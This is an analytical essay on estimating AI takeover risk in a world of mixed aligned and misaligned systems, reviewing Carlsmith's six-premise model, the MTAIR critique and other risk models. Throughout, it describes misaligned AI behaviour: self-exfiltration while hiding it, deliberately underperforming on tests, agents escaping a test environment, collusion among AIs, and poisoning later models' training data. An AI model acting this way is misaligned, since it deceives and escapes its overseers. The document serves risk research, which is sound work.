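# Estimating AI takeover risk when aligned and misaligned systems coexist

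## Aligned and misaligned systems in the same world

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future, against human wishes, in a way people cannot reverse. No such event has happened, so researchers cannot estimate its probability from past cases. Instead, they usually split the event into a chain of smaller ones, give each a probability, and multiply. This method is easiest to apply to a world with one very powerful AI, which either tries to take over or does not. But companies in several countries build advanced AI, and each trains its systems differently. Some of those systems could turn out safe while others do not. The chance of a takeover would then also depend on which side has more computing power, whether the safe systems can stop the dangerous ones, and other interactions between them.

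### Takeover and alignment

The strictest condition in the definition is irreversibility. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways civilisation could fail, counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and will never have a realistic means of restoring it. People could be numerous and rich and still meet that description, but a temporary period of dependence would not count. Policy documents tend to use the term "loss of control" instead and define it slightly less strictly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for governments, requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires only that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Because these definitions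 describe different events, a probability estimated for one should not be used for another.

Takeover, as defined here, includes cases where many AIs gain power without coordinating. Joseph Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, an essay on controlling very advanced AI, is wary of the word "takeover" because it suggests one coordinated effort. Many AIs with different aims could each escape human control separately, continue competing and trading with one another and with better-behaved AIs, and collectively end up with all the power. He compares this to humans, who dominate the planet even though no group of them ever coordinated to rule it. The definition excludes cases in which people knowingly and freely hand power to AI systems. But Carlsmith notes that handing over power can make a later seizure easier. For example, an AI that already does most of a laboratory's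 security work is well placed to sabotage it.

*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies at least three meanings of "alignment" in the research literature. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it, others if it avoids worsening social ills such as misinformation, and others if it does not pursue undesirable ends in the real world, including a takeover. Only the last concern matters for estimating takeover risk. From here on, an *aligned system* is therefore an AI system that does not seek power in ways its legitimate overseers would reject, even when it could succeed. A *misaligned system* is one that would seek power in such ways in some circumstances it is likely to meet.

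Much bad behaviour, such as a chatbot inventing references, does not count as misalignment under these definitions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes failures of competence from failures of objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a stock was still trying to do what its designers wanted. Faulty objectives also don't always lead a system to seek power. In another of his examples, an AI that runs an electricity grid has a flaw in its goals that makes it cut off one town during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but the system is not hacking into extra computers or resisting the engineers who come to fix it.

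The words "circumstances it is likely to meet" also come from a distinction Carlsmith draws. He calls a system fully aligned with respect to power-seeking if no physically possible input would lead it to seek power in unintended ways because of its objectives, and practically aligned if none of the inputs it will actually receive would do so. The practical standard is the one that matters for what happens, but it makes alignment depend on the setting. The same model might be aligned while it answers customers' questions and misaligned once its developer has it manage a data centre for weeks without supervision.

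A system's ability to take over is separate from its intention and its opportunity to do so. A *takeover-capable system* is one that could take over, alone or with copies of itself, if nothing of similar ability opposed it. That condition matters because such a system might lose to an equal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three requirements for loss of control: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the access and permissions it needs. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that alignment would be enough to keep a system under control, but strong enough safeguards might also control a system that is not aligned.

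### Four developers

Suppose that four developers, A, B, C and D, each have a takeover-capable system in wide use. The systems from A, B and C are aligned, but D's is misaligned. Given a long task and little supervision, D's system would copy itself to outside servers and hide that it had done so. This is a *mixed deployment*, a period in which some frontier systems in use are aligned and others are misaligned.

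The *composition* of a mixed deployment is which systems are aligned, which are not, and what share of capability and resources each side holds. "One in four" leaves out those shares. D might run a twentieth of the world's AI computing power or more than half of it, and its system might be slightly behind the other three or a year ahead. Carlsmith's essay allows for a case in which one actor has built safe superintelligent AI and still cannot prevent a takeover, because more reckless actors hold too much of the overall power.

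The mix of aligned and misaligned systems also includes those that a company uses only internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of misalignment risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

One reason to expect the four to differ is that developers vary in their methods and in how much care they can take. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies may come under pressure to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. Small details of training also matter. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. An agent whose goal was the coin and an agent whose goal was the location would have behaved identically throughout training, and the difference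 would show only when the coin moved. Two developers with similar training methods could get different results this way, and a single developer's model could behave well on nearly everything and badly on the rest.

The coin experiment suggests a worse problem, which is that nobody can yet tell by examining the four systems which one is D's. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 recent studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication (an AI's ability to copy itself to new machines unaided). They graded each study on whether it measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. No study earned a high grade on the last criterion. The systems in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer tests may do better. But the improvement may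 be limited, because a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties might be one that no responsible researcher would run.

Test results are even harder to trust if the system can tell that it is being tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. Uuk and colleagues are more doubtful about this kind of awareness, since a model can repeat memorised facts about itself without real self-knowledge. The two judgements may concern different skills, since spotting an artificial-looking prompt is easier than understanding one's own situation. Either way, a good test record is weak evidence of alignment. D may sincerely believe that its system is as safe as A's, and anyone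 estimating the risk has to treat the mix of aligned and misaligned systems as uncertain.

### Misalignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that the gravest forms of misuse depend on alignment, because an operator who cannot get an AI to pursue his goals cannot rely on it to establish a dictatorship for him. They also suggest that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse even as they address the risk of takeover.

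In misuse, a person supplies the AI's aim, whereas in misalignment the AI pursues power that nobody in charge of it asked for. In Carlsmith's essay, a dictator puts an AI general in command of his army and orders it to seize a neighbouring country. If the general obeys, the crime is the dictator's. If it later refuses to give the army back, it has gone rogue. Likewise, in the four-developer world, A's system does not become a second misaligned system if a criminal uses it to plan an attack.

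The distinction between aligned and misaligned systems is less clear when an owner wants their AI to take over. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, observe that some owners may want this, perhaps because they think the AI would govern better than people do. An AI that obeys such an owner is doing what its overseer wants, but the rest of humanity still loses control to a machine. By Carlsmith's test this is misuse, since the user intended it, though everyone except the owner might find it hard to tell from misalignment. An estimate of misalignment risk is cleaner if it leaves such cases out.

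A takeover estimate that leaves out misuse can be low even if AI is dangerous in other ways. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that is at least as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work), lists takeover by misaligned AGI as one of five catastrophic risks. Aligning every frontier system would by itself remove only that one. Catastrophic misuse could even become more likely if people learned that misaligned takeover was not a realistic danger.

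### A three-step model, and where it goes wrong

A *stage-based model* estimates risk by multiplying the probabilities of successive events, each conditional on the earlier ones. "Conditional" means that the second probability assumes the first event has happened, the third assumes the first two, and so on. Here is a toy version with invented numbers:

1. Someone builds takeover-capable AI: 80%.
2. The AI is misaligned, given step 1: 30%.
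3. The misaligned AI takes over, given steps 1 and 2: 50%.

Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12, or a 12% chance of takeover. If the world has only one AI, this calculation is valid and people can disagree only about the inputs.

With four developers, step 2 no longer has a clear meaning, because "the AI is misaligned" could mean that one particular system is misaligned, that at least one of the four is, or that all of them are. If each developer's system has a 30% chance of being misaligned, these three readings have very different probabilities.

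| Meaning of step 2 | Probability if the four cases are independent | Takeover risk, other steps unchanged | Probability if all four succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's system is misaligned | 30% | 12% | 30% |
| At least one system is misaligned | 76% | 30% | 30% |
| All four systems are misaligned | 0.8% | 0.3% | 30% |

The 76% is the chance that at least one of the four systems is misaligned, 1 − 0.7⁴, and the 0.8% is the chance that all four are, 0.3⁴. The rows assume the same 30% chance of misalignment for each developer, yet the estimated risk varies almost a hundredfold. In the last column the rows agree, because systems that are always either all aligned or all misaligned can be treated as one system.

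Step 3 has a similar fault, because its 50% figure is given without specifying which systems, if any, would oppose the misaligned ones. If all four systems are misaligned, people face them with no aligned AI of similar ability to help. If only D's is misaligned, three aligned systems of similar ability may oppose it, and there is no reason to expect one figure to fit both cases. The step needs a *containment probability*, the chance that misaligned systems fail to take over given a particular mix of aligned and misaligned systems. The omission matters a lot under the independence assumption, because about 75% of the probability then falls on worlds where some of the four are aligned and some are not.

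Real models are more carefully specified than this toy model. Carlsmith's six premises, for instance, refer to "some" deployed systems. Still, picturing a single AI visibly affects people's estimates. One anonymous respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 experts, said they would have given a more polarised forecast if they had expected a single superintelligence, which would be either aligned or catastrophically misaligned.

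### Three views of a mixed world

People who expect a mixed world can disagree completely about what follows. Some expect the aligned systems to contain the misaligned ones. The three capable systems that A, B and C have could look for D's intrusions, repair the software it exploits and warn people about what it is doing. Otto and SammyDMartin mention a popular version of this idea, in which "good AI" stops "bad AI", and associate it with the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

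They give reasons to think defence could fail even when many systems are aligned. D's system can break laws that the defenders must obey. It also needs to win in only one area, if winning there is enough for a takeover. They leave the balance between attack and defence uncertain, and conclude that humanity might face an existential threat in a world of many AIs even after researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment.

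Others doubt that today's mix of aligned and misaligned systems is a good guide to future risk, because the mix changes. A's next model may be worse aligned than its last, or D may win A's customers. *Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that the first AGI is not dangerously misaligned but that more powerful later systems are. Someone who holds this view can still be optimistic about containment in the short run.

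Much of the disagreement is about facts, including whether failures occur together, a question already raised by the table. *Correlated alignment failure* is the tendency of different developers' systems to be misaligned together because of shared causes. If the correlation is very strong, mixed worlds are rare, and there is little hope of containment because there would be no aligned systems to contain the misaligned ones. If it is weak, mixed worlds are the norm, and at least one failure is likely when there are many developers.

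Whether defence can win depends on the *offence–defence balance*, which compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop it. The aligned side could hold out with even a modest share of resources if the balance favours defence, but three aligned systems out of four might not be enough if it favours offence strongly enough.

It also matters whether AI systems would expose one another or collude. *Collusion* is cooperation among AI systems against the interests or instructions of the people they serve. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum post, imagines many AGIs of roughly equal ability and considers the suggestion that people could stay safe by playing them off against each other. The worry in its title is that AGIs with conflicting goals might still find it more convenient to oppose humans together than to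 oppose each other. Whether systems would collude affects how many of them count as misaligned, as well as how a conflict would go. Carlsmith counts helping other rogue AIs as rogue behaviour, so if B's system would knowingly cover for D's misaligned system, B's is misaligned too.

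## How stage-by-stage risk models treat aligned systems

The best-known stage-based model comes from Carlsmith's 2021 report, which sets out a six-premise argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith gives each premise a credence (a subjective probability) on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The argument is about APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what gaining power would do for them.

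| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
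| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Takeover, as defined earlier, happens at premise 5, so 5.4% is the figure to compare with other takeover estimates. Premise 6 adds a judgement about how bad the resulting future would be.

Carlsmith rounds the total to 5% and asks readers to treat it as tentative. When he put low-end and high-end credences into the same six premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient. He also regards the product as a lower bound, since a power-seeking catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so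 it's unclear whether he had become more worried about alignment, the world's response, or how soon APS systems would arrive.

### Where aligned systems enter Carlsmith's argument

Premises 1 and 2 are about whether people can and will build APS systems, which doesn't depend on alignment. Premise 3 is the first to involve aligned systems, but it only compares how hard they are to build with how hard misaligned ones are. It would be true if nobody managed to align anything, and also if careful developers did the extra work to align their systems while careless ones didn't.

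Carlsmith considers the number of developers when he discusses deployment decisions, which bear on premise 4. Once a few actors can build APS systems, he expects more and more to become able to, unless someone actively prevents it. These actors will differ in caution, risk tolerance and what they stand to gain. He grants that their systems' safety could be correlated, because they all face the same technical problem. But if safety takes any real care, having more developers makes it more likely that at least one fails, and premise 4 requires only some failures. He adds that developers who spend less on alignment may scale up faster, so the least careful developers could end up with the most powerful systems.

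Carlsmith also briefly mentions AI helpers at the deployment stage, where some systems might help people detect deception by others. Their main role comes after deployment, in what he calls correction, when people notice that a system is seeking power and stop it (premise 5). He expects misaligned systems to face a world better defended than that of 2021, partly by narrow AI tools and partly by systems whose behaviour people have managed to align, at least in some settings. A misaligned system that outperforms the best individual workers might still lose to an organisation equipped with aligned AI. Likewise, its hacking skill matters relative to the cyber defences of its own time.

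He also gives reasons why correction could fail despite such help. If alignment makes systems more expensive or less capable, people who defend themselves with aligned AI are at a competitive disadvantage. Misaligned systems might behave well for a long time after deployment and turn against humans only once other systems have disrupted society enough to make doing so worthwhile. And if capabilities rise very quickly, a lead of a few months could become a large advantage in power. He thinks the human position is tenuous if basically all of the most capable systems are misaligned and also drive most economic and technological growth, even if no single system dominates.

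So the report covers most of the considerations that matter in a mixed world, but it combines them all into one number. Carlsmith explains his 40% for premise 5 only briefly. He says a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the disempowerment of humanity, but that a world that has suffered it is already in a dire state and may not organize an effective response. He doesn't say what share of the systems in that world he assumes are aligned, or how a larger share would change the 40%.

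The yes-or-no form of premise 5 also leaves out an intermediate outcome that he discusses separately. People who can't dislodge a misaligned system, or won't make the sacrifices needed to do so, might compromise and share power with it. He doubts that this would be stable, since a system with long-term goals would keep seeking more power. Such a compromise seems easier to imagine if capable aligned systems also exist, and a risk estimate has to account for it.

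### The MTAIR model

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked, asked other researchers to review his argument and give their own credences. In 2023 the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project turned the argument and the reviews into an interactive model using Analytica, a program for influence diagrams. Users can set their credence in each of the six premises with a slider and compare the result with the reviewers'. The median reviewer's credences imply a 9.15% chance of existential catastrophe. A few reviewers have no total because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem.

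The reviewers disagreed so much that the MTAIR team modelled the disagreement itself. For each of the six premises, they fitted a logit-normal distribution to the reviewers' answers. The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line so that a normal distribution can describe them. The team gave each normal distribution the same variance as the reviewers' logits, converted random draws back to probabilities, and multiplied them across the six premises. In the resulting distribution, about 10% of expert opinion lies above a 17% chance of catastrophe and about 5% lies above 27%.

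Modelling the spread this way has an odd effect. When the team kept Carlsmith's credences at the centre and widened the distributions around them, the median estimate fell from 5% to about 0.75%, as if ignorance made the world safer. The fall is an illusion. The sensible single figure for someone unsure which credences are right is the mean, and the mean hardly moved. The reason is an identity from elementary statistics:

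E[*xy*] = E[*x*]E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*)

If the covariance is zero, the mean of a product equals the product of the means, however wide the distributions are. The MTAIR model treats its six inputs as independent, which sets the covariance to zero, but its builders acknowledge that the inputs are probably not independent.

The independence assumption is especially doubtful for premises 3 and 5, because a person who thinks alignment is very hard will usually also expect few aligned systems to be around when a misaligned one causes trouble. Suppose half of the experts give both premises 60% and the other half give both 20%. The average credence in each premise is 40%, so a model that treats the inputs as independent gives 16% for the two together. But the pessimists' own product is 36% and the optimists' is 4%, and the average of those is 20%.

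### What "alignment is hard" leaves open

The most useful criticism of the MTAIR model came from a workshop that one of its builders held with fellows of PIBBSS, a research fellowship in AI safety. The participants thought the best way to make the argument deductively valid was to read premise 3 as claiming both that alignment is hard enough that at least one APS system somewhere is misaligned, and that any given deployed system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned.

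Even on that reading, premise 3 doesn't rule out aligned APS systems. The leading projects might be careful and succeed while reckless competitors deploy something dangerous. Anyone giving a credence for premise 4 therefore has to consider several very different worlds. In some, people already use aligned systems for defence. In others there are no such systems, but earlier accidents have provoked a strong response from governments and companies. A misaligned system might also appear without warning and improve too fast for anyone to react. Or progress might be slow but every system might still be misaligned, leaving no aligned AI to help when things go wrong. The correct credence for premise 4 is the average chance of trillion-dollar damage across these worlds, weighted by how likely each world is. Premise 5 requires a similar calculation. The participants concluded that this makes it hard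 to reach an overall answer to either premise.

A single probability for premise 5, such as Carlsmith's 40%, doesn't show how much the estimate depends on the other systems that exist. One person might answer 40% because she thinks the risk is the same whatever the other systems are like. Another might give the same answer because she thinks the risk is 70% if no aligned system of similar ability exists and 10% if several do, and considers the two cases equally likely. Good evidence that most frontier systems were aligned should make the second person much less worried but shouldn't change the first person's estimate. To distinguish these views, a model needs a separate containment probability for each composition of aligned and misaligned systems, as in the next section's calculation.

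Several participants proposed splitting premise 3 in two. Premise 3a would cover how likely people are to build misaligned APS systems, and 3b how difficult it is to create aligned ones. Their main aim was to clarify how the difficulty of alignment affects decisions to deploy, along with the chance that developers detect misalignment beforehand. The split also separates two cases that Carlsmith's single premise can't distinguish. If misaligned systems are likely and aligned ones are achievable, both kinds will probably exist, but if aligned ones are out of reach, only people and weaker tools will be there to oppose the misaligned ones.

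The split would still not be enough for an estimate, because both kinds of system could exist whether the misaligned ones had 5% of the computing power or 60%, and whether they arrived a year before the aligned ones or a year after. The difficulty of a technique also doesn't directly determine how widely it is used, since a difficult one can spread to everyone if one developer publishes it, and an easy one may go unused if it costs money.

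Workshop participants also found the trillion-dollar threshold awkward. A quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure might never cause that much damage before it succeeded, and a system that seemed aligned could gain resources legitimately because people kept delegating power to it. Participants also asked whether money spent on mitigation and defence should count towards the trillion. If it does, a world that spends heavily on aligned AI systems to keep misaligned ones in check could pass the threshold on defence spending alone, and premise 4 would be true even though containment was working.

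### Soares's objection to multiplying stages

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks Carlsmith's method produces numbers that are much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he points out that if a person tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step, and so keeps each credence near 50%, an argument with *n* steps gives an answer near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the argument is about. Six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith had also offered a three-step version, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, and its product is again about 5%. Soares noticed that 5% lies between the two figures that credences of 50% would give.

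He tried the exercise on himself. His credences for the three-step version were around 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick answers for the six-step version were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. His beliefs about AI had not changed in between, so he took the gap as a sign that he too was setting the later probabilities too low.

He argues that the probabilities of later stages, given the earlier ones, should be high because a world that has passed the early stages is not typical. If the first few steps of a prediction come true, whatever caused them is probably still operating, and the person who predicted them probably had some insight. He also objects to dividing only the catastrophe into steps that must all happen, since someone could do the same to survival. Survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem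 and a competent research culture. Modest-sounding credences of 50%, 75% and 60% in these would give people a 22.5% chance of surviving.

Carlsmith replied that some predictions do need many separate things to happen. A forecast that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats him deserves a very low probability, and it would be a mistake to avoid multiplying just because the product is small. He thinks an argument should be split into the claims that are actually separate, and he considers "AI arrives", "alignment is hard" and "we fail and die" to be different claims about which a reasonable person can be uncertain separately. He also thinks people might well survive even if not all three of Soares's conditions for survival are met. But he partly conceded on premise 5, saying he had been thinking about revising it to reflect a stronger link between a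 trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment.

A mixed world creates one such link. Numerous and effective aligned systems would usually stop misaligned ones before the damage reached a trillion dollars. A world that has already suffered that damage is therefore more likely than average to have aligned systems that are few, weak, or too late. Anyone who assumes average defenders when estimating premise 5 will underestimate the risk. Soares is right about the direction of the error in this case, but its size depends on how much difference aligned systems make.

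His objection also rules out accounting for aligned systems by adding a seventh premise, "and the aligned systems fail to stop it". Premise 5 already includes the chance that somebody stops the misaligned systems, so the extra premise would count the same defence twice. With a credence of 50%, it would cut Carlsmith's total to about 2.6%. The model has to treat the presence of aligned systems as a fork instead, with different later probabilities on each branch.

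Soares himself puts little weight on the fork. He thinks a sufficiently capable AI could destroy humanity quickly, for instance with self-replicating nanomachines, and that few systems would ever be able to cause a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. In his view, an aligned system helps mainly if its developers use it early for a "pivotal action" that decisively prevents any other AI from wiping out the planet. Carlsmith mainly pictures years of work with imperfect systems, during which people correct mistakes with help from AI tools. Much of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% comes from their disagreement over how fast and how decisive the first dangerous systems would be, and that disagreement would remain even if the bias in the method were removed.

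### Other ways to divide up the risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put the events in a different order. They are economists, and they want to know how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. Their event tree starts with the arrival of transformative AI (AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people), with probability *p*₁. Then comes an AI takeover, with probability *p*₂. Only after that do they ask whether the AI is misaligned, with probability *p*₃. An AI that starts out aligned can still go wrong later if it resists correction of its goals, with probability *p*₄. This gives

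p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

where "doom" means human extinction or permanent disempowerment. With all four probabilities at 50%, the total is 12.5% plus 6.25%, or about 19%. A third of that comes from an AI that was aligned when it took over.

The order works because "takeover" here means any case in which AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. That includes people willingly giving up control to stay competitive, and even a benevolent AI that makes everyone rich. Alignment enters the tree only after a single AI is in charge, so an aligned system can be the ruler but not one of several systems that keep a misaligned rival out of power.

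Growiec and Prettner make this simplification because software is easy to copy, so they expect small differences in intelligence between rival AIs to compound until one of them may dominate. They add that a lasting balance of power among several AIs would also be bad for people's influence and access to resources. If one AI does come to dominate, a mix of systems could enter the tree through *p*₃, read as the probability that the winner is misaligned. In the world with four developers, where only D's system is misaligned, *p*₃ would be 25% if each system had an equal chance of winning, and more if breaking the rules gave D's system an advantage. The mix would also affect *p*₂, since aligned systems might use their strength to keep people in charge. Growiec and Prettner's numbers for the tree are only illustrations, and they say that to their knowledge nobody has yet asked experts to estimate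 *p*₁ to *p*₄.

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start instead with four ways humanity could avoid destruction by AI. Technical barriers might prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research that would make it so. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Destruction requires all four to fail. If each had a 50% chance of failing after the earlier ones had failed, the risk would be about 6%. Soares's worry about the number of steps applies here too.

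Aligned systems fit more naturally into this structure than into the economists' tree. In a mixed world, the story about goals is true of some systems and false of others, and humanity's survival depends on detecting and disabling the misaligned ones. Aligned AI could do much of that work. But the two stories would no longer be separate lines of defence, because success in detection would depend on how far alignment had succeeded. An estimate would need a probability of successful detection for each degree of success in alignment, the same branching that Carlsmith's model lacks.

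Engineers who study smaller accidents also use chains of events, and they tend to be more explicit about defences. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) models the kind of incident that occurred in July 2026, when AI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the production systems of the company Hugging Face. In its five-stage chain, an agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, escapes its test environment, obtains usable credentials, keeps its access long enough to act, and avoids detection. A simulated run counts as an incident only if all five happen.

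The simulation ran 100,000 times for each of four security set-ups, with the agent's capability and the strength of four kinds of control drawn at random for each run. Weak controls of every kind led to an incident in 2.5% of runs. Strong network isolation alone reduced this to 1.9%, strong monitoring alone to 1.1%, and strong controls of every kind to 0.3%. The best and worst set-ups stayed the same in all 300 trials that changed every coefficient in the model at random by up to 25%. The percentages are not evidence about the real world, because the inputs were chosen by judgement, as the paper states. The simulation can show only how defences combine if the assumptions are right.

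This model could represent an aligned AI as a better monitor. But the monitor might be a copy of the agent it watches, or another model from the same developer, so the two could share a flaw. Ozer and colleagues sample the strength of monitoring independently of the agent's capability and don't link it to the agent's goals. These assumptions are reasonable for a firewall, but for an AI monitor they exclude the possibility that the defence fails for the same reason that the agent misbehaved.

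Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI offer a more general framework in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They define risk as the frequency of attempts, multiplied by the probability that every step in a chain succeeds, multiplied by the resulting harm. For a given scenario, they estimate how many actors would attempt an attack, how often each would try, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a success would do. They first make these estimates for attackers with little or no AI, then ask experts how results on AI benchmarks should change each factor, and combine the answers by simulation. They have tested the method mostly on cybercrime but intend it to cover loss of control too.

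Applied to takeover, the method would treat misaligned systems as the "actors" and would have the advantage of counting them. It also counts repeated attempts, which Carlsmith's premises leave implicit. Aligned systems would affect the chance of success at each step, and small effects compound across steps. Suppose that D's system makes ten independent attempts a year and that each attempt needs three steps, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 8%. If aligned defenders halve the chance at every step, it falls to about 1%. This assumes that D's system learns nothing from its failures, which is a strong assumption about a system capable of takeover. Murray and colleagues do not list the number of defenders as a factor, so an analyst would have to add the composition and work out how each step depends on it.

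### Company risk reports

AI companies, which are in the best position to know what their own systems do, have begun to publish their own assessments of misalignment risk. Each assessment covers only one side of a world that contains both aligned and misaligned systems. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered the models that Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025. It concluded that the risk of those models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

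Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers harm from misaligned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, the company's most capable models as of July 15, 2026. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The report lists eight pathways to catastrophic harm, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or poisoning the training data of later models. It separates known misalignment from misalignment the company might have missed, and misalignment that appears everywhere from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts.

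One of the eight listed pathways involves a Claude model undermining research and development at another large AI company. This could change the mix of aligned and misaligned systems by making that company's next model misaligned. But Anthropic's definition of the risk excludes harm that starts with a competitor's model. That limit is sensible for a company assessing its own products, but it means the assessment doesn't cover the world's total risk.

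Adding up several companies' risk reports would not give the total takeover risk. Suppose each of four developers correctly reported a 1% chance that its own systems would cause a takeover. The chance of at least one takeover would be about 3.9% if the four risks were independent, and 1% if they always occurred together. Both figures assume that each company's estimate already accounts for how the other three companies' systems would help or hinder its own. METR's pilot assessment in early 2026 came closer to covering the whole industry, because it examined the risk from agents inside four companies during the same month. Similar assessments could eventually provide data for estimating the composition of aligned and misaligned systems.

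For now, the evidence from individual companies is too weak to classify any company's systems as aligned with confidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from its models automating research was very low. In its August report, Anthropic bases its case largely on not having seen severe misalignment, which it treats as evidence of low risk because it thinks its models are unlikely to be able to plan and act against it undetected. For misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, it also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not yet capable enough. A model that is safe because it is not yet capable enough may be either aligned or misaligned, so a low risk rating today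 doesn't establish whether the same company's systems would be aligned once they were capable of a takeover.

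## How to calculate risk when the mix of systems is uncertain

The person who estimated a 40% risk was averaging a 70% risk in worlds without capable aligned systems and a 10% risk in worlds with several, weighting each by its probability. If good evidence makes her 90% sure that several aligned systems will exist, her estimate falls to 16% (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1), although she hasn't changed her mind about how a conflict would go in either kind of world.

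The same calculation works for any number of compositions. An analyst lists them so that exactly one will turn out to be true. A takeover has to happen under one of them, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of each composition occurring together with a takeover. Each of those is the probability of the composition times the probability of takeover given that composition:

P(takeover) = Σ P(*c*) × P(takeover | *c*)

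Here *c* is a composition, and Σ is the sum over all compositions. If the composition includes a misaligned system, the last factor is one minus the containment probability; otherwise it is zero by definition. The sum is conditional on takeover-capable AI existing, so a full estimate also multiplies it by the probability that such AI exists.

The formula is a standard rule of probability. The hard part is deciding what a composition should include and where the weights should come from. The numbers in the worked examples below illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

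### What a composition has to record

The risk depends on which developers have misaligned systems as well as how many do. Suppose exactly one of four developers has a misaligned system. One developer owns 55% of the computing power and the other three own 15% each. A misaligned system takes over with probability 40% if it belongs to the large developer and 4% if it belongs to a small one. If all four developers are equally likely to have the misaligned system, the risk is 13%. If the large developer is three times as likely as each of the others to have it, perhaps because it grew by spending less on alignment, the risk is 22%. Both cases have one misaligned system in four, so anyone who gives a single containment probability for that mix is assuming, without saying so, how likely each developer is to fail.

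Timing also affects the risk, and a lead measured in months is hard to interpret without knowing each side's computing power. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries and that help fades as the gap closes. A follower equally far behind but with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. If both countries pause for two years, the original follower's catch-up time falls to under six months, because computing power keeps growing while the capability gap stays the same. Gan notes that the scenario is invented. But if the leader's system were aligned and the follower's were not, a six-month lead could give the defenders 12 months to prepare or less than six.

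In the same model, the benefit of a pause depends heavily on what the first country to finish can do. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A 24-month pause by both, with safety research continuing, cuts this to 7% if the first to reach the most advanced AI ends the danger from both programmes, for example by intervening against its rival. If the follower's programme runs to its own finish instead, the pause cuts the chance only to 79%. Gan's "catastrophe" is broader than takeover, but a takeover model needs the same two pieces of information. Which system arrives first, and how far ahead, belongs in the composition, and whether it can stop the others belongs in the containment probability. An analyst who mixes the two can mistake evidence that an aligned system will come first for evidence that it will win.

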